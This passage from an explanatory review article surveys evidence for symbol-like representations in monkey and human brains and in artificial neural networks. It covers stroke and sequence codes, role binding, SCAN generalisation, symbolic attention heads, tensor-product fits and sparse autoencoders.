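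### Limits of the evidence

Tian and colleagues acknowledge that animals' symbols may lack important features of human ones. One is reversible reference, which lets a person who has learned that the word "cup" refers to a cup also go from the cup to the word. Another is recursion, which allows one structure to contain another of the same kind, as in "Bill thinks that Mary loves John". They also mention higher-order relations, such as noticing that two pairs are alike because each contains two identical things.

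The evidence comes from only two monkeys, a usual number for this kind of research, and it is correlational because the researchers recorded activity in the ventral premotor cortex without changing it. If the monkeys depend on this activity to choose a stroke, silencing the area should make them lose or mix up their own strokes. Stimulating the area to produce the pattern for a circle should make them more likely to draw an ambiguous picture as a circle. Tian and colleagues note that damage to ventral premotor areas in people can disrupt their knowledge of actions, but such damage is much less precise than these experiments would be.

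The three criteria may also be too weak. The PREreview comment distinguishes combining actions into a structured sequence from performing them one after another. A monkey could copy a new figure by looking at what remained, choosing a familiar stroke that fitted part of it, and repeating this until nothing was left. It would reuse its strokes without representing any relation between them. The activity in the ventral premotor cortex would still meet all three criteria, because the recombination criterion requires only that a stroke's pattern recur in new figures. The activity could still be symbolic, but reusable units alone are not enough for the language of thought Fodor and Pylyshyn had in mind.

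Rockefeller University's *The neural basis of thought symbols identified for the first time* presents the study as the first evidence of the neural basis of "the basic units of thought", which is a much broader claim than the paper makes. The paper suggests only that basic symbolic operations may exist in many species. Its data are about finger strokes in one drawing task, and do not show that monkeys use the same activity to reason about anything else.

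### Rules for putting strokes in order

The same group also studied how monkeys follow rules for ordering strokes, which it calls an action grammar. *Neural Substrates of a Symbolic Action Grammar in Primate Frontal Cortex* (Tian, Garzón and colleagues, 2025) describes two such rules. One was to draw all the shapes of one kind before starting the next, such as all the circles and then all the lines. The other was to treat two shapes as a unit, such as a line and a circle that make a lollipop. The monkeys trained on pictures with at most two circles or lines but followed the rules in pictures with up to four.

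In *Neural representation of action grammar structure in primate frontal cortex* (January 2026), Tian, Hanuska and colleagues then looked for neural activity that represents such rules. The paper was still a preprint in April, according to Tian's *Curriculum Vitae* (2026). The monkeys learned to draw every example of shape A, then of shape B, then of shape C. If A is a circle, B a line and C a chevron, a picture with two circles, three lines and one chevron requires drawing both circles, then the three lines, then the chevron. No cue told the monkeys which stroke came next, and they succeeded on their first attempts at new pictures.

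While the monkeys drew, neural activity reflected whether they were on A, B or C, even when a different shape filled that role. It also reflected their position within a run, such as the second of three lines. These signals were strongest in the preSMA, where activity had differed between single strokes and strokes within figures in the first study. Tian, Hanuska and colleagues suggest that the brain may run something like a loop in a computer program, which repeats one action until no repetitions remain and then moves to the next action.

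This answers part of the PREreview objection, because a role that different shapes can fill depends on how a stroke relates to the rest of the sequence. But the monkeys might still have chosen one stroke at a time, drawing another circle whenever they saw one left to trace. A signal for position within a run could then reflect how many shapes remained in view. Removing the picture before the monkey starts to draw would distinguish between these explanations, though the monkey would also need to remember the items and their order.

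Liu, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *A neural circuit algorithm for action grammar*, give a more detailed account of how neurons could follow such a rule. They trained an artificial network to produce one shape m times and then another n times. Before the network starts, its activity represents m and n along two perpendicular directions. In a simplified version, the plan for two circles and three lines is the point (2, 3). Each circle moves the activity one step along the first direction, first to (1, 3) and then to (0, 3). The network then switches to lines, with the 3 unchanged. It can produce longer sequences than it was trained on by starting further along the same directions, for example at (4, 3).

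Researchers can test Liu and colleagues' account in monkeys. It predicts, for example, that activity during planning will represent the two numbers along separate directions, and that it will still represent the second number after the switch from one shape to the next.

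## How neurons keep order and roles apart

"The dog bit the man" and "The man bit the dog" contain the same three concepts. If each concept always activates the same neurons, knowing which neurons are active is not enough to tell who bit whom. This is called the binding problem. Reusable symbols make it harder to avoid, because the more similar the response to "dog" is across sentences, the less it indicates about whether the dog bit or was bitten.

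### Four possible solutions

The brain could have separate cells for small combinations of words and roles, but not for every sentence. With 10,000 nouns and 1,000 verbs, there are about 10,000 × 1,000 × 10,000, or 100 billion, sentences like "The dog bit the man", which is more than the number of neurons in the brain. As the psychologist Joshua Greene notes in Neuroscience News' *Building New Thoughts*, no neurons could exist in advance for the thought that Joe Biden beat Vladimir Putin at Scrabble. Having a separate group of cells for each noun in each of two roles, such as "dog as agent" and "dog as patient", is more feasible because it would take only 20,000 groups.

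Neurons could also use timing to keep roles apart. Suppose every group fires 40 times a second. For "The dog bit the man", the neurons for "dog" fire at the same moments as neurons for "agent", while those for "man" fire with neurons for "patient" half a cycle later. For "The man bit the dog", the pairs change but the firing rates do not. If pulses within 6 milliseconds of each other count as simultaneous, a 25-millisecond cycle has room for only four pairs.

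The brain could also use a separate slot for each role, either a separate group of neurons or a separate kind of pattern across shared neurons. Finally, it could briefly strengthen the connections between the neurons for "dog" and those for "agent". Both groups could then fall silent, and activating the "agent" neurons later would reactivate the "dog" neurons.

| Solution | Activity for "dog" as agent and as patient | What else recordings should show |
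|---|---|---|
| Cells for combinations | Different cells fire | Cells that respond to a combination but not to its parts elsewhere |
| Synchronised firing | Same cells and rates, different timing | More role errors when the timing is disturbed |
| Slots | Different patterns, perhaps across the same cells | A decoder for the agent works whoever the patient is |
| Fast changes in connections | Possibly no difference | Memories that survive a period of silence |

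### A subspace for each position

The best evidence for slots comes from monkeys remembering the order of locations. Xie, Hu and colleagues (2022, *Geometry of sequence working memory in macaque prefrontal cortex*) showed two macaques two or three of six locations on a ring, one after another. The monkeys waited 2.5 to 4 seconds and then looked at the same locations in order. During the wait, the researchers used a microscope and a fluorescent protein to record 3,609 neurons in one monkey's lateral prefrontal cortex and 1,716 in the other's.

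Three different locations out of six can form 6 × 5 × 4 = 120 sequences. The brain could represent each sequence separately, or it could add together patterns that each represent one location at one position in the sequence, which requires only 6 × 3 = 18 patterns. Xie and colleagues found the second kind of code, with a separate subspace for each position.

A subspace is a limited set of directions within the space of population activity, as a tabletop is a flat surface within a room. For example, four neurons could encode two locations, each written as two numbers, with top = (0, 2) and right = (2, 0). A first location of (x, y) would change the neurons' firing rates by (x, y, x, y), and a second location of (x, y) would change them by (x, y, −x, −y).

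| Sequence | Change from first location | Change from second location | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top, then right | (0, 2, 0, 2) | (2, 0, −2, 0) | (2, 2, −2, 2) |
| Right, then top | (2, 0, 2, 0) | (0, 2, 0, −2) | (2, 2, 2, −2) |

A later circuit can recover the first location by averaging neurons 1 and 3, then neurons 2 and 4. For the top row, this gives (2 − 2)/2 = 0 and (2 + 2)/2 = 2, or (0, 2), which is the top location. Taking half the difference within each pair instead recovers the second location, (2, 0), which is on the right. Every neuron helps encode both locations, but changing the second does not affect the reading of the first, because the two subspaces are at right angles.

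In the first monkey's recordings, the three subspaces were nearly at right angles to each other, and each was two-dimensional. Within each one, the patterns for the six locations formed a ring like the one on the screen. The ring was smaller for later positions in the sequence, and it almost disappeared when the monkey made a mistake. The second monkey had a similar code for two locations, but the result was less clear for three.

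The subspaces were also reusable. A decoder trained on all sequences but one could identify the first and second locations in the remaining sequence. Decoders trained on sequences of two locations worked on sequences of three, and vice versa. If a monkey remembered only the second location correctly, a decoder for the second location could still identify it. Not every recording site passed these tests. The monkeys had also practised the sequences, so the experiment does not show how the code handles new ones.

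The small overlaps between subspaces matched the monkeys' mistakes. Subspaces for neighbouring positions overlapped more than those for distant ones, and the monkeys mostly swapped neighbouring items. Overlap and swaps both increased towards the end of the sequence. A later study, *Flexible control of sequence working memory in the macaque frontal cortex* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), gave monkeys tasks that required sorting a sequence. Activity within the subspaces predicted what the monkeys did on single trials. This strengthens the case that the brain uses the code, although neither result came from changing the neural activity.

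*A recurrent neural network model of prefrontal brain activity* reports that subspaces at right angles appear even in untrained artificial networks if two items arrive through separate input channels, so they are not always a sign of a learned solution. Separate channels are a less convincing explanation for Xie's monkeys, because the same six places on the screen were used for every position in the sequence. *A mechanistic theory of planning in prefrontal cortex* adds that the subspaces for successive steps of a plan are active at the same time but not fully independent, and that correlations between the neurons reflect the structure of the task even during rest.

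### How closely this resembles tensor products

The four-neuron example is a tensor product, which Smolensky proposed as a way to combine fillers with roles by multiplying them. The fillers are the locations, and the roles are (1, 1) for "first" and (1, −1) for "second". Xie and colleagues argue that the prefrontal cortex uses codes of this kind. Their simplest model used the same two-dimensional map of locations in all three subspaces, multiplied by a different strength for each position in the sequence. Its similarity to the data was between 0.95 and 0.99, where 1 is perfect.

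The match is weaker at the level of single neurons. If each neuron held one number from Smolensky's grid, its preferred location would stay the same at every position or switch to the opposite side of the ring. Many neurons' preferences shifted by other amounts. One neuron preferred location 6 for the first item, a place between 4 and 5 for the second, and a place between 3 and 4 for the third. A tensor product would produce such shifts if each neuron mixed several numbers from the grid. The mixing loses no information, so the population can still work as Smolensky described. However, the recordings show only the resulting patterns, not how the brain produces them.

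About a third of the neurons contributed to each subspace, with much overlap, so the code is distributed. It is also an analogue code for place, because neighbouring locations have similar patterns. But the pattern for a location changes with its position in the sequence, and a decoder trained on the first position did poorly on the others. The code therefore preserves order but loses invariance across positions. By contrast, decoders for picture neurons in the human medial temporal lobe worked across positions but did not reveal the order. The brain may need both kinds of code, one for what an item is and one for its position in the sequence.

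### Who did what to whom

Position in a sequence differs from role in an event. In "The man was bitten by the dog", the man comes first but is the patient. Frankland and Greene (2015), in *An architecture for encoding sentence meaning in left mid-superior temporal cortex*, used fMRI to look for a code for roles as people read sentences. They swapped the agent and patient, as in "The truck hit the ball" and "The ball hit the truck", and varied the wording without changing the meaning.

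Activity patterns in the left mid-superior temporal cortex, a strip along the side of the brain, differed between sentences that used the same words to describe opposite events. In a second experiment, one part of this region carried information about the agent (who acted) and a neighbouring part about the patient (who was acted on). The study also linked activity in the region to the amygdala, which suggests that other parts of the brain use the information. Damage to the region impairs people's ability to work out who did what to whom.

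In a follow-up, *Two Ways to Build a Thought*, Frankland and Greene (2020) asked how general these roles are. A broad role, such as "cow as agent", applies to any verb, while a narrow role, such as "cow as attacker", applies to only one. The researchers analysed scans of 48 people who had read 240 sentences made from six nouns and eight verbs. They fitted models to 200 sentences at a time and tested them on the other 40.

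Broad roles predicted activity in the temporal region, while narrow roles predicted it in part of the prefrontal cortex. In the hippocampus, events that shared a narrow role had dissimilar patterns, which may keep similar memories apart. Broad roles are closer to variables than narrow roles are, because a rule about agents can apply to any event. They also require far fewer combinations, since the number of narrow roles grows with the number of verbs.

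A third study, *Neural encoding of semantic structures during sentence production* (Giglio, Hagoort and Ostarek, 2024), only partly supports the earlier findings. The researchers scanned Dutch speakers who read a sentence, did a short number task, and then said the sentence aloud. Half the sentences of interest were passive. In a whole-brain comparison, a model with roles did not fit the activity in any area significantly better than a plain list of the kinds of people mentioned. In the six language regions they examined, a model with roles did better than a model of the verbs alone only in the left inferior frontal gyrus, which includes Broca's area. Of the three regions from the 2020 study, only the temporal one carried information about roles. Giglio and colleagues suggest that their fast scanning method may have weakened the signal from the other two.

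The temporal region therefore has the most consistent support, but fMRI can't show how its neurons bind words to roles. Each small area that Frankland and Greene measured contained roughly a million neurons, according to the student magazine Yale Scientific. So the neighbouring areas for agent and patient might contain separate slots, cells for combinations such as "dog as agent", or overlapping subspaces that are unevenly spread. fMRI is also far too slow to detect synchrony between individual pulses.

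*A Model for Structured Information Representation in Neural Networks of the Brain* proposes that one group of neurons represents "truck" whatever the truck's role, and that this group activates a linked pattern in a separate area that represents roles. Researchers could test this with electrodes. If the model is right, a decoder should be able to recover the truck's role from the second area but not from the first.

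### How synchrony has fared

The idea that synchronised firing binds features together attracted wide interest after 1989, when Charles Gray, Wolf Singer and colleagues recorded from the visual cortex of cats. Neurons responding to different parts of one long moving bar fired in step, but not when two bars moved in opposite directions. Later tests gave the idea less support. In 2003 Alexander Thiele and Gene Stoner showed monkeys two overlapping sets of stripes that appeared either to move as one pattern or to slide across each other. Neurons in the motion area MT were no more synchronised for the single pattern than for the sliding stripes.

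Xie's results show that firing rates alone contain the order of a sequence, so the brain does not need synchrony to store it. They do not rule out synchrony, because the fluorescent signal was too slow to reveal the timing of individual pulses. Xie and colleagues say that a code based on fine timing could exist alongside the subspaces.

Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Oscillatory control over representational geometry of sequence working memory*, found that rhythmic activity in the frontal cortex of macaques was selectively associated with the subspaces for particular positions in a sequence. The association also held for longer sequences, and it broke down when the monkeys made errors. Fang and colleagues conclude that the rhythms help to bind each incoming item to its position. If so, timing may direct an item into the right subspace, and the subspace may then keep it separate from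 the others. But these results are not evidence that the neurons for an item and the neurons for its role fire in synchrony.

### Bundle memory

van Gils, Sommers and colleagues (2026), in *Rate-Coding Bundle Memory*, propose a model that relies on fast changes in connections. It has 28 neurons for attributes such as "blue" and "square", and a set of memory neurons that have no meaning of their own. When the model receives a description of something new, the memory neurons compete until one wins. The winner's connections with the active attributes then grow stronger. In the basic rule, the change is a learning rate multiplied by the activity of the two neurons. With a rate of 0.5 and both neurons at 0.9, the connection gains 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.405 in one step, and if either neuron is silent it gains nothing. The memory neuron now stands for a "bundle" of attributes, much as a variable in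 a program holds a value.

Suppose the model receives descriptions of a big blue square and a small blue triangle. If it then receives "blue", both memories match. A control neuron detects the ambiguity and stops the competition between them until another word arrives. If that word is "small", the triangle's memory neuron wins and reactivates "triangle". Other control neurons detect new objects and clear the memory between sentences. The model succeeded in over 95% of trials on every task. Removing the ambiguity neuron's connections left the model unable to tell two similar objects apart, while removing the competition made it merge separate memories.

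This shows that simple neural mechanisms can store arbitrary combinations after a single presentation. But the model's artificial language has no subjects or objects, and van Gils and colleagues acknowledge that the model cannot yet handle "A man bit his dog". They suggest splitting "bite" into two roles, biting and being bitten, and linking a bundle for each role into a larger one. They also tuned the model by hand and say its settings may fit the sentence patterns in their tests too closely.

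Several of its predictions are open to testing:

- One presentation should strengthen connections in both directions between attribute neurons and a memory neuron, and only for the attributes of that object.
- When a description is ambiguous, one part of the hippocampus (CA3) should keep several candidate memories active, while another (the dentate gyrus) should select a single memory.
- Brain activity should contain separate signals for novelty and ambiguity, and these should affect what the person stores or retrieves.
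- The brain should retrieve bundles one at a time.

The last prediction fits poorly with Xie's findings in monkeys, whose prefrontal cortex represented all the locations at once throughout the wait. The model may better suit the hippocampus, where there is good evidence that connections change quickly. Van Gils and colleagues note that people with hippocampal damage have trouble working out whom a pronoun refers to, a task that requires temporarily linking the pronoun to a person. A decisive experiment would block the fast strengthening of connections without changing ongoing activity. If bindings depend on that strengthening, people or animals should still recognise each item but mix up which items belong together.

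### Nested structure

Even a complete solution for "The dog bit the man" would leave structures that contain other structures. The expressions 3x + 1 and 3(x + 1) use the same symbols in the same order but group them differently. Dehaene, in *Human Singularity and Symbolic Tree Structures*, proposes that only humans represent such groupings as nested trees. Stanislas Dehaene, who was also a member of Xie's team, distinguishes five kinds of knowledge about sequences:

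1. which item comes next, and when;
2. which items form a chunk;
3. which item is first, second or third;
4. abstract patterns, such as ABA;
5. trees, in which groups contain other groups.

Other animals have the first four. For example, tamarin monkeys can pick out recurring groups of syllables from a continuous stream, and rats, macaques and chimpanzees can recognise patterns such as ABA. But apes that learned tens or hundreds of signs did not combine them systematically according to a complex grammar.

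Brain recordings support the claim that humans use trees. In one fMRI study, adults read 12-word sequences that ranged from unrelated words to a complete sentence. The larger the phrases, the more active the left inferior frontal gyrus and part of the left temporal lobe became, even when nonsense words replaced most of the meaningful ones. Electrodes in patients' brains showed that as someone reads "two sad girls often cried", activity rises over the first three words and drops after "girls", when the reader can combine them into one phrase. Activity depends on how many words and finished phrases have not yet been combined, and a phrase counts about as much as a single word. Models based only on how likely one word is to follow another fitted the data less well.

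The drop after "girls" could by itself reflect simple chunking, which animals also do. The stronger evidence for trees is that finished phrases combine further as units. Recordings from humans can't show that other species lack this ability, though, and the behavioural evidence on animals is disputed. Dehaene rejects a claim that birds had mastered a simple nested grammar, citing critics of the experiments. But in 2020 Stephen Ferrigno and colleagues reported that monkeys could learn to arrange brackets in nested order, such as ( [ ] ), although they needed more training than children aged three to five. This counts against a strict version of the hypothesis, in which no other animal can learn any nested structure, but is compatible with the weaker claim that humans learn such structures unusually easily.

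Some linguists also doubt that people routinely use nested trees for language. Dehaene argues that people use trees outside language too, because mathematics and memory for geometrical patterns also depend on nested structure but mostly use different brain areas from language. He suggests that trees may have evolved first for space or geometry, in which case simpler versions might exist in animals.

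Nobody yet knows how neurons encode these trees. If every role had its own subspace, like the positions in Xie's sequences, the number of subspaces would multiply with each level of nesting, as the size of tensor products does. The drop in activity at the end of a phrase suggests the brain may instead compress the phrase into a single pattern that fits into one slot. If so, a decoder trained to identify single words as agents should also work on whole phrases in that role, such as "two sad girls".

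## Symbol-like structure inside artificial neural networks

Researchers can test for symbols more directly in artificial networks than in brains, because they choose a network's training data and can record and change every unit in it. They first tested only behaviour, checking whether a network could combine familiar parts in new ways. More recently, they have looked inside networks for representations of those parts.

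### Recombining known commands

In *Generalization without Systematicity* (2017), Lake and Baroni trained networks to translate commands into sequences of actions. Their language, SCAN, has 13 words, six actions and 20,910 commands. "Jump thrice" means JUMP JUMP JUMP, and "jump opposite left and walk thrice" means LTURN LTURN JUMP WALK WALK WALK, where LTURN is a left turn. Anyone who understands "run", "run twice" and "jump" should also understand "jump twice".

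They tried 180 designs of recurrent network, a type that reads a command one word at a time. Each network learned from some of the commands and then had to carry out the rest. The best scores depended heavily on which commands the researchers held back:

| Commands held back for the test | Best score |
|---|---|
| A random 20% | 99.8% |
| Those that need more than 22 actions | 20.8% |
| All combinations that include "turn left" | 90.3% |
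| All combinations that include "jump" | 1.2% |

The networks could therefore generalise well to commands that resembled the ones they had learned. They did much better with "turn left" than with "jump" because the action LTURN also occurs in the answers to commands such as "walk left", so the training data included it in combination with other actions, while JUMP occurred only by itself. In one network, the vectors for "run" and "look" had a similarity of 0.73, where 1 means that they point in the same direction. The closest vector to "jump" had a similarity of only 0.15, and what the network had learned about "run" did not carry over to "jump".

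The "jump" test may be too harsh because, as Lake and Baroni acknowledge, a network might have no evidence that jumping is the same sort of action as walking. A symbolic system would need that information too, as Aizawa argued about John and Mary. Yet even after they added eight combinations with "jump" to the training data, Lake and Baroni found that the best network got only 38.3% of the others right. It needed 32 combinations to reach 88.4%, far more than a learner with a general rule for "twice" should need.

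In *Rearranging the Familiar* (2018), Loula and colleagues tested the networks on commands such as "jump around right", which rearranged words they already knew from other commands, and also concluded that the networks did not learn compositionally. *Compositionality decomposed* (2019) reported that convolutional networks, which process neighbouring words together, did better on SCAN but still made unsystematic errors. *Jump to better conclusions* (2018) argued that SCAN does not necessarily test for strong generalisation. If so, even a high score would be weak evidence of systematicity.

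### Training on many small grammars

Lake and Baroni later got much better results by changing the training. In *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network* (2023), they trained a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, on a long series of tiny artificial languages, each with its own randomly generated grammar. For each language, the network received a few sentences with their meanings and had to interpret new ones. Memorising word meanings didn't help because they changed from one language to the next, so the training favoured a general procedure for working out word meanings from examples and combining them.

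The researchers then gave the network and 25 people the same test, in which invented words stood for coloured circles. The test had 14 examples and 10 questions. For example, if "dax" means a red circle, "dax fep" means three red circles, and "zup" means a yellow circle, then "zup fep" should mean three yellow circles, even though "zup" has appeared only by itself, like "jump" in SCAN.

People gave the right answer 80.7% of the time and the network 82.4%. When the answer was longer than any in the examples, people were right 72.5% of the time and the network 77.8%. Both sometimes treated a word like "fep" as the name of another colour. Networks with similar training had error rates below 1% on SCAN's tests of new words.

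The network's match to human errors is less impressive than its match to human scores, because the researchers had included typical human mistakes in the training data at about the rate people made them. A network trained only on correct answers predicted people's answers less well.

Woydt and colleagues question whether the 2023 network is systematic. They compared the 200 grammars used to check it with the 100,000 training grammars, ignoring which word named which operation, and found that 179 of the 200 used a combination of operations that had already occurred in training. The network might therefore have memorised the combinations and needed only to match words to operations.

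The network also made errors that a systematic learner should not make. It scored 41%, 52% and 54% on its three worst grammars. In the worst one, "fep" meant "twice" and "gazzer" meant "thrice", but the network confused the two. The only example of "fep" also contained "gazzer", although "gazzer" had several clear examples of its own. In another grammar, the network grouped the words differently in questions with the same structure.

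The overlap between grammars made memorising possible but doesn't show that it happened. Comparing the network's scores on the 179 familiar combinations and the 21 new ones would help to settle this. The errors are also hard to compare with human performance, because Lake and Baroni tested people on one grammar, while these errors come from the network's worst three grammars out of 200. But the inconsistent grouping is still evidence against a fixed rule, however people would have done on those grammars.

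*The dynamic interplay between in-context and in-weight learning* suggests why the two generations of network behaved differently. The earlier networks had to learn "jump" by changing their connection strengths, which doesn't naturally produce compositional generalisation. The 2023 network learned new words in context, from examples in its input, while its connections stayed fixed. In-context learning can be compositional, both in networks trained on many related tasks and in language models trained on ordinary text. These findings don't establish whether in-context learning uses anything like symbols.

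### Attention heads that handle variables

Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, looked for variables using the kind of pattern that Marcus had played to infants. A language model read two examples of an ABA or ABB pattern and had to complete a third. One item was

iac ilege iac / ptest yi ptest / ks ixe …

and the answer was "ks". The model Llama-3.1 70B was right 95% of the time. The researchers chose the fragments at random, so familiar phrases could not have supplied the answers.

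A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and passes a vector for each token through many layers. Within a layer, components called attention heads move information between tokens. A head computes a "query" vector for the current token, and a "key" vector and a "value" vector for each earlier token. It multiplies each number in the query by the matching number in a key and adds the products. The higher the total for an earlier token, the more of that token's value the head passes on. Because the key and value are separate vectors, a head can find a token by one property and pass on another.

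Yang and colleagues found three kinds of head that work in sequence:

1. Symbol abstraction heads, in early layers, turn tokens into variables. At the second "iac", a head finds the matching first "iac" and passes on its position in the example, which is "first". This position acts as the variable A. In "iac ilege ilege", the result would be "second", or B.
2. Symbolic induction heads, in middle layers, work out the pattern. At the end of the text, they look back at the last token of each complete example, where the variable is stored, and predict that A comes next.
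3. Retrieval heads, in later layers, turn the variable back into a token. They use A to find the first token of the unfinished example, "ks", and copy it.

The first step discards the token's identity, as a small example shows. Let iac = (3, 0), ilege = (0, 3), first = (1, 0) and second = (0, 1). At the second "iac", the query (3, 0) scores 3×3 + 0×0 = 9 against the first token and 3×0 + 0×3 = 0 against the second. The model converts these scores into weights that add up to 1, here almost exactly 1 and 0. The head therefore passes on almost exactly (1, 0), the vector for "first", and would do the same for "ptest yi ptest".

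To test whether the heads carry variables, the researchers copied the heads' activity from one text into another. In a shortened example, the texts are "iac ilege iac / ks ixe" and "ilege iac iac / ixe ks". The right answer to both is "ks", but the rule in the first text is to repeat the first item, and the rule in the second is to repeat the second item. If a head carries only the token, copying its output from the second text into the first should leave the answer as "ks". If it carries the variable, the answer should move towards "ixe". The answer moved towards "ixe" for the abstraction and induction heads. In a similar test of retrieval heads, the copied activity carried the token.

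The model also depended on these heads. When the researchers disabled heads of any one kind, starting with the most influential, the probability of the right answer quickly fell to zero. When they started with the least influential heads in the same layers, it fell to zero only after they had disabled almost all the heads. This is stronger evidence than the recordings of the monkeys' drawing symbols provide, because the researchers who made those recordings did not change the neural activity.

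The variables pass the test of invariance. A decoder trained to distinguish ABA from ABB with one set of tokens was over 98% accurate with a completely different set, although the heads' outputs also kept some information about the tokens. The variables also pass the test of recombination within this task, since any token can fill either of them. The experiment did not test whether they are categorical, because two tokens were always either identical or different. Researchers could test this by gradually blending two tokens' vectors and checking whether the heads' output switches abruptly from A to B.

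Yang and colleagues found all three kinds of head in the nine newer models they tested, but no robust evidence of abstraction heads in four versions of the older GPT-2, which did poorly at the task. They also found the three stages when models solved analogies between strings of letters or between words. But the heads that mattered for word analogies were often different from those that mattered for the other tasks. The models seem to use the same strategy across tasks but with partly specialised components, whereas a general-purpose symbol system could use the same components for every task.

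Wessel's *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* shows that the circuit is present before a model can use it reliably. Given one example, models were right 17% of the time. Copying in activity from texts with more examples raised this to 88%. More examples therefore seem to strengthen an existing circuit, which could explain why accuracy improves gradually even though the circuit handles variables.

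### How networks come to use variables

A transformer's separation of queries, keys and values might make these heads easy to learn, even though nobody designed them. Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, trained small networks on ABA and ABB patterns to find out whether the design or the data mattered more. Their transformers developed abstraction heads, but not the other two kinds. These networks applied the pattern by rotating the vectors for the A and B tokens so that the correct one ended up in the part of the activity that determines the answer.

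Li and Webb measured how much networks relied on variables by subtracting the average activity for A and adding the average activity for B, or the reverse. If a network relies on the variable, its answer should change to fit the other pattern. The answer never changed this way when the training data contained only 50 different tokens. It changed 5% of the time with 100 tokens and almost every time with 500 or more. With 100 tokens, training on ten patterns instead of two raised the rate to 95%. A network can succeed with few tokens by learning statistics about each one, although much longer training eventually produced variables in that case too.

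The network's design mattered much less. A simple network without attention heads also changed its answer every time, in all five training runs, though it took about twice as long as the transformer to learn the task. So networks can learn to use variables without a built-in mechanism for them, which counts against the view that such mechanisms must be innate.

One of these experiments comes close to Fodor and Pylyshyn's test of systematicity. During training, each token appeared in only one role, A or B, and the researchers then tested the networks with the roles reversed. Networks trained with 100 tokens failed, but those trained with a large vocabulary succeeded. Systematicity therefore depended on varied training, since the networks' design alone did not guarantee it.

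### Roles and fillers in a network's vectors

Smolensky's tensor products were a proposal for how people could build a network that represents structure. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, tested whether ordinary networks develop such codes by themselves. Smolensky is one of the authors. They tried to replace a network's vector with

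W(f₁ ⊗ r₁ + f₂ ⊗ r₂ + …) + b,

where each f is a filler, each r is its role, W is a fixed set of weights that can stretch and rotate the result, and b is a fixed shift. The researchers decide what counts as a filler and a role, then fit the numbers so that the formula's vectors resemble the network's. Finally, they put the formula's vectors into the network and see whether it still gives the right output.

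They began with small networks that copied, reversed or rearranged lists of up to six letters. The best roles gave each letter's position from both ends of the list, so that M in "Q M Z C" had the role "one letter before, two after". Across four kinds of network tested on three tasks each, these roles gave an average accuracy of 97.3% in the worst of the 12 cases and above 99% in the others. Roles based on neighbouring letters, like those in Rumelhart and McClelland's past-tense network, did worse even though there were 729 of them compared with 21, so the formula's success does not come simply from having many numbers to adjust.

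The team then studied GPT-OSS-20b, a language model from OpenAI, on arithmetic, logic, computer code and three sentence-rewriting tasks. They replaced the model's vectors in every layer for each problem. With the best set of roles, the model's accuracy stayed within 2.4 percentage points of normal on all six tasks. These roles were specific to the task, such as "adjective describing the object", and each token's vector had to include information about the tokens before it.

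The researchers could also edit one part of a structure. When the model was working on −2 + 3 × −4, they subtracted the formula's pattern for "3" in that position and added the one for "8", which changed the model's answer from −14 to −34. In "The economists stopped the polite tourists", they changed the role of "polite", and the model responded as if the economists were polite. Across 31 kinds of edit, the model gave the intended answer 90.3% of the time on average.

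Fodor and McLaughlin argued that the parts of a tensor product can't cause anything because they are not separately present. The edits weaken this argument. "Polite" has no separate place in the vector, and changing its role alters every number, yet the model's behaviour changes in the way one would predict from the roles and fillers. But the study does not explain how the model produces these vectors, and a formula with different roles might fit them equally well.

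The team tested recombination by fitting the formula without any list that contained certain pairs, such as C in third place. The formula still worked on those lists in almost every network. It could not have done so if the networks used an unrelated pattern for each pair, so this is good evidence that they combine reusable parts. A filler's contribution changes with its role, as in the monkey's memory for sequences, but in a regular way, so the code is invariant once the role is taken into account.

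However, the networks themselves had been trained on these pairs. McCoy and colleagues cite Kim and Linzen (2020), in which networks trained on sentences where "hedgehog" was only ever the subject often made mistakes when it was the object. They suggest that a network may develop compositional representations only for combinations in its training data. If so, a network could have reusable parts and still fail tests like "jump".

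The networks do less well on the test of categorical structure. In one experiment, McCoy and colleagues trained a separate network to reconstruct a complex sentence from a language model's vector for the final full stop. It reproduced 71% of sentences word for word from vectors in the middle layer of GPT-OSS, and 96% from the formula's vectors, although it had never trained on the formula's vectors. They conclude that the model's own vectors are a noisy version of an exact symbolic structure, which fits Smolensky's view that symbols describe networks approximately. Roles based on word order worked better than roles based on grammar, so the experiment is not evidence for the nested trees that Dehaene describes.

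### Features from sparse autoencoders

The formula works only if researchers guess the fillers and roles in advance. A sparse autoencoder finds candidate parts without such guesses. Researchers use it because many units in language models are polysemantic, possibly due to superposition, which Yan and Hayden also propose for hippocampal neurons.

The autoencoder is a small additional network that learns from a very large number of the model's vectors. It first converts each vector into a list of feature strengths, usually with many more features than the model has units. It then tries to rebuild the vector by multiplying each feature's direction, d, by its strength, a, and adding the results:

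rebuilt vector = a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + a₃d₃ + …

In a standard version, strengths can't be negative, and training minimises

(size of the error)² + λ × (a₁ + a₂ + a₃ + …),

where researchers choose the number λ. The second term penalises active features, so most of them end up at zero for any one vector. Researchers then look at the texts that activate a feature and give it a name.

In the earlier example of superposition, two neurons represented "dog" as (1, 0), "tax" as (−0.5, 0.87) and "spoon" as (−0.5, −0.87). If two units in a model used the same directions, an autoencoder that had found all three could describe (−1, 1.74) as "tax" alone, with a strength of 2.

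Features can also affect what a model does. McCoy and colleagues mention a 2024 study by Templeton and colleagues that found a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge. When the researchers strengthened it, the model kept bringing up the bridge. But a feature that changes behaviour when strengthened is not necessarily one of the parts the model itself uses.

One reason for doubt is that the penalty can lead the autoencoder to learn the wrong parts. Suppose a model represents a dog that bites someone by adding "dog", (1, 0), and "agent", (0, 1), which gives (1, 1). An autoencoder could describe this with two features of strength 1, for a total strength of 2. It could also use one feature, "dog as agent", with direction (0.71, 0.71) and strength 1.41. Both descriptions rebuild the vector almost exactly, but the single feature has a lower penalty. If the autoencoder has enough features available,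 it may therefore learn the single feature and miss that the model combines two reusable parts. The number of features, which researchers also choose, can affect which parts they find.

An autoencoder that finds only separate words faces the binding problem, because it gives "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" the same features. McCoy and colleagues argue that methods for interpreting networks should look for combinations of fillers and roles instead of treating every feature as indivisible.

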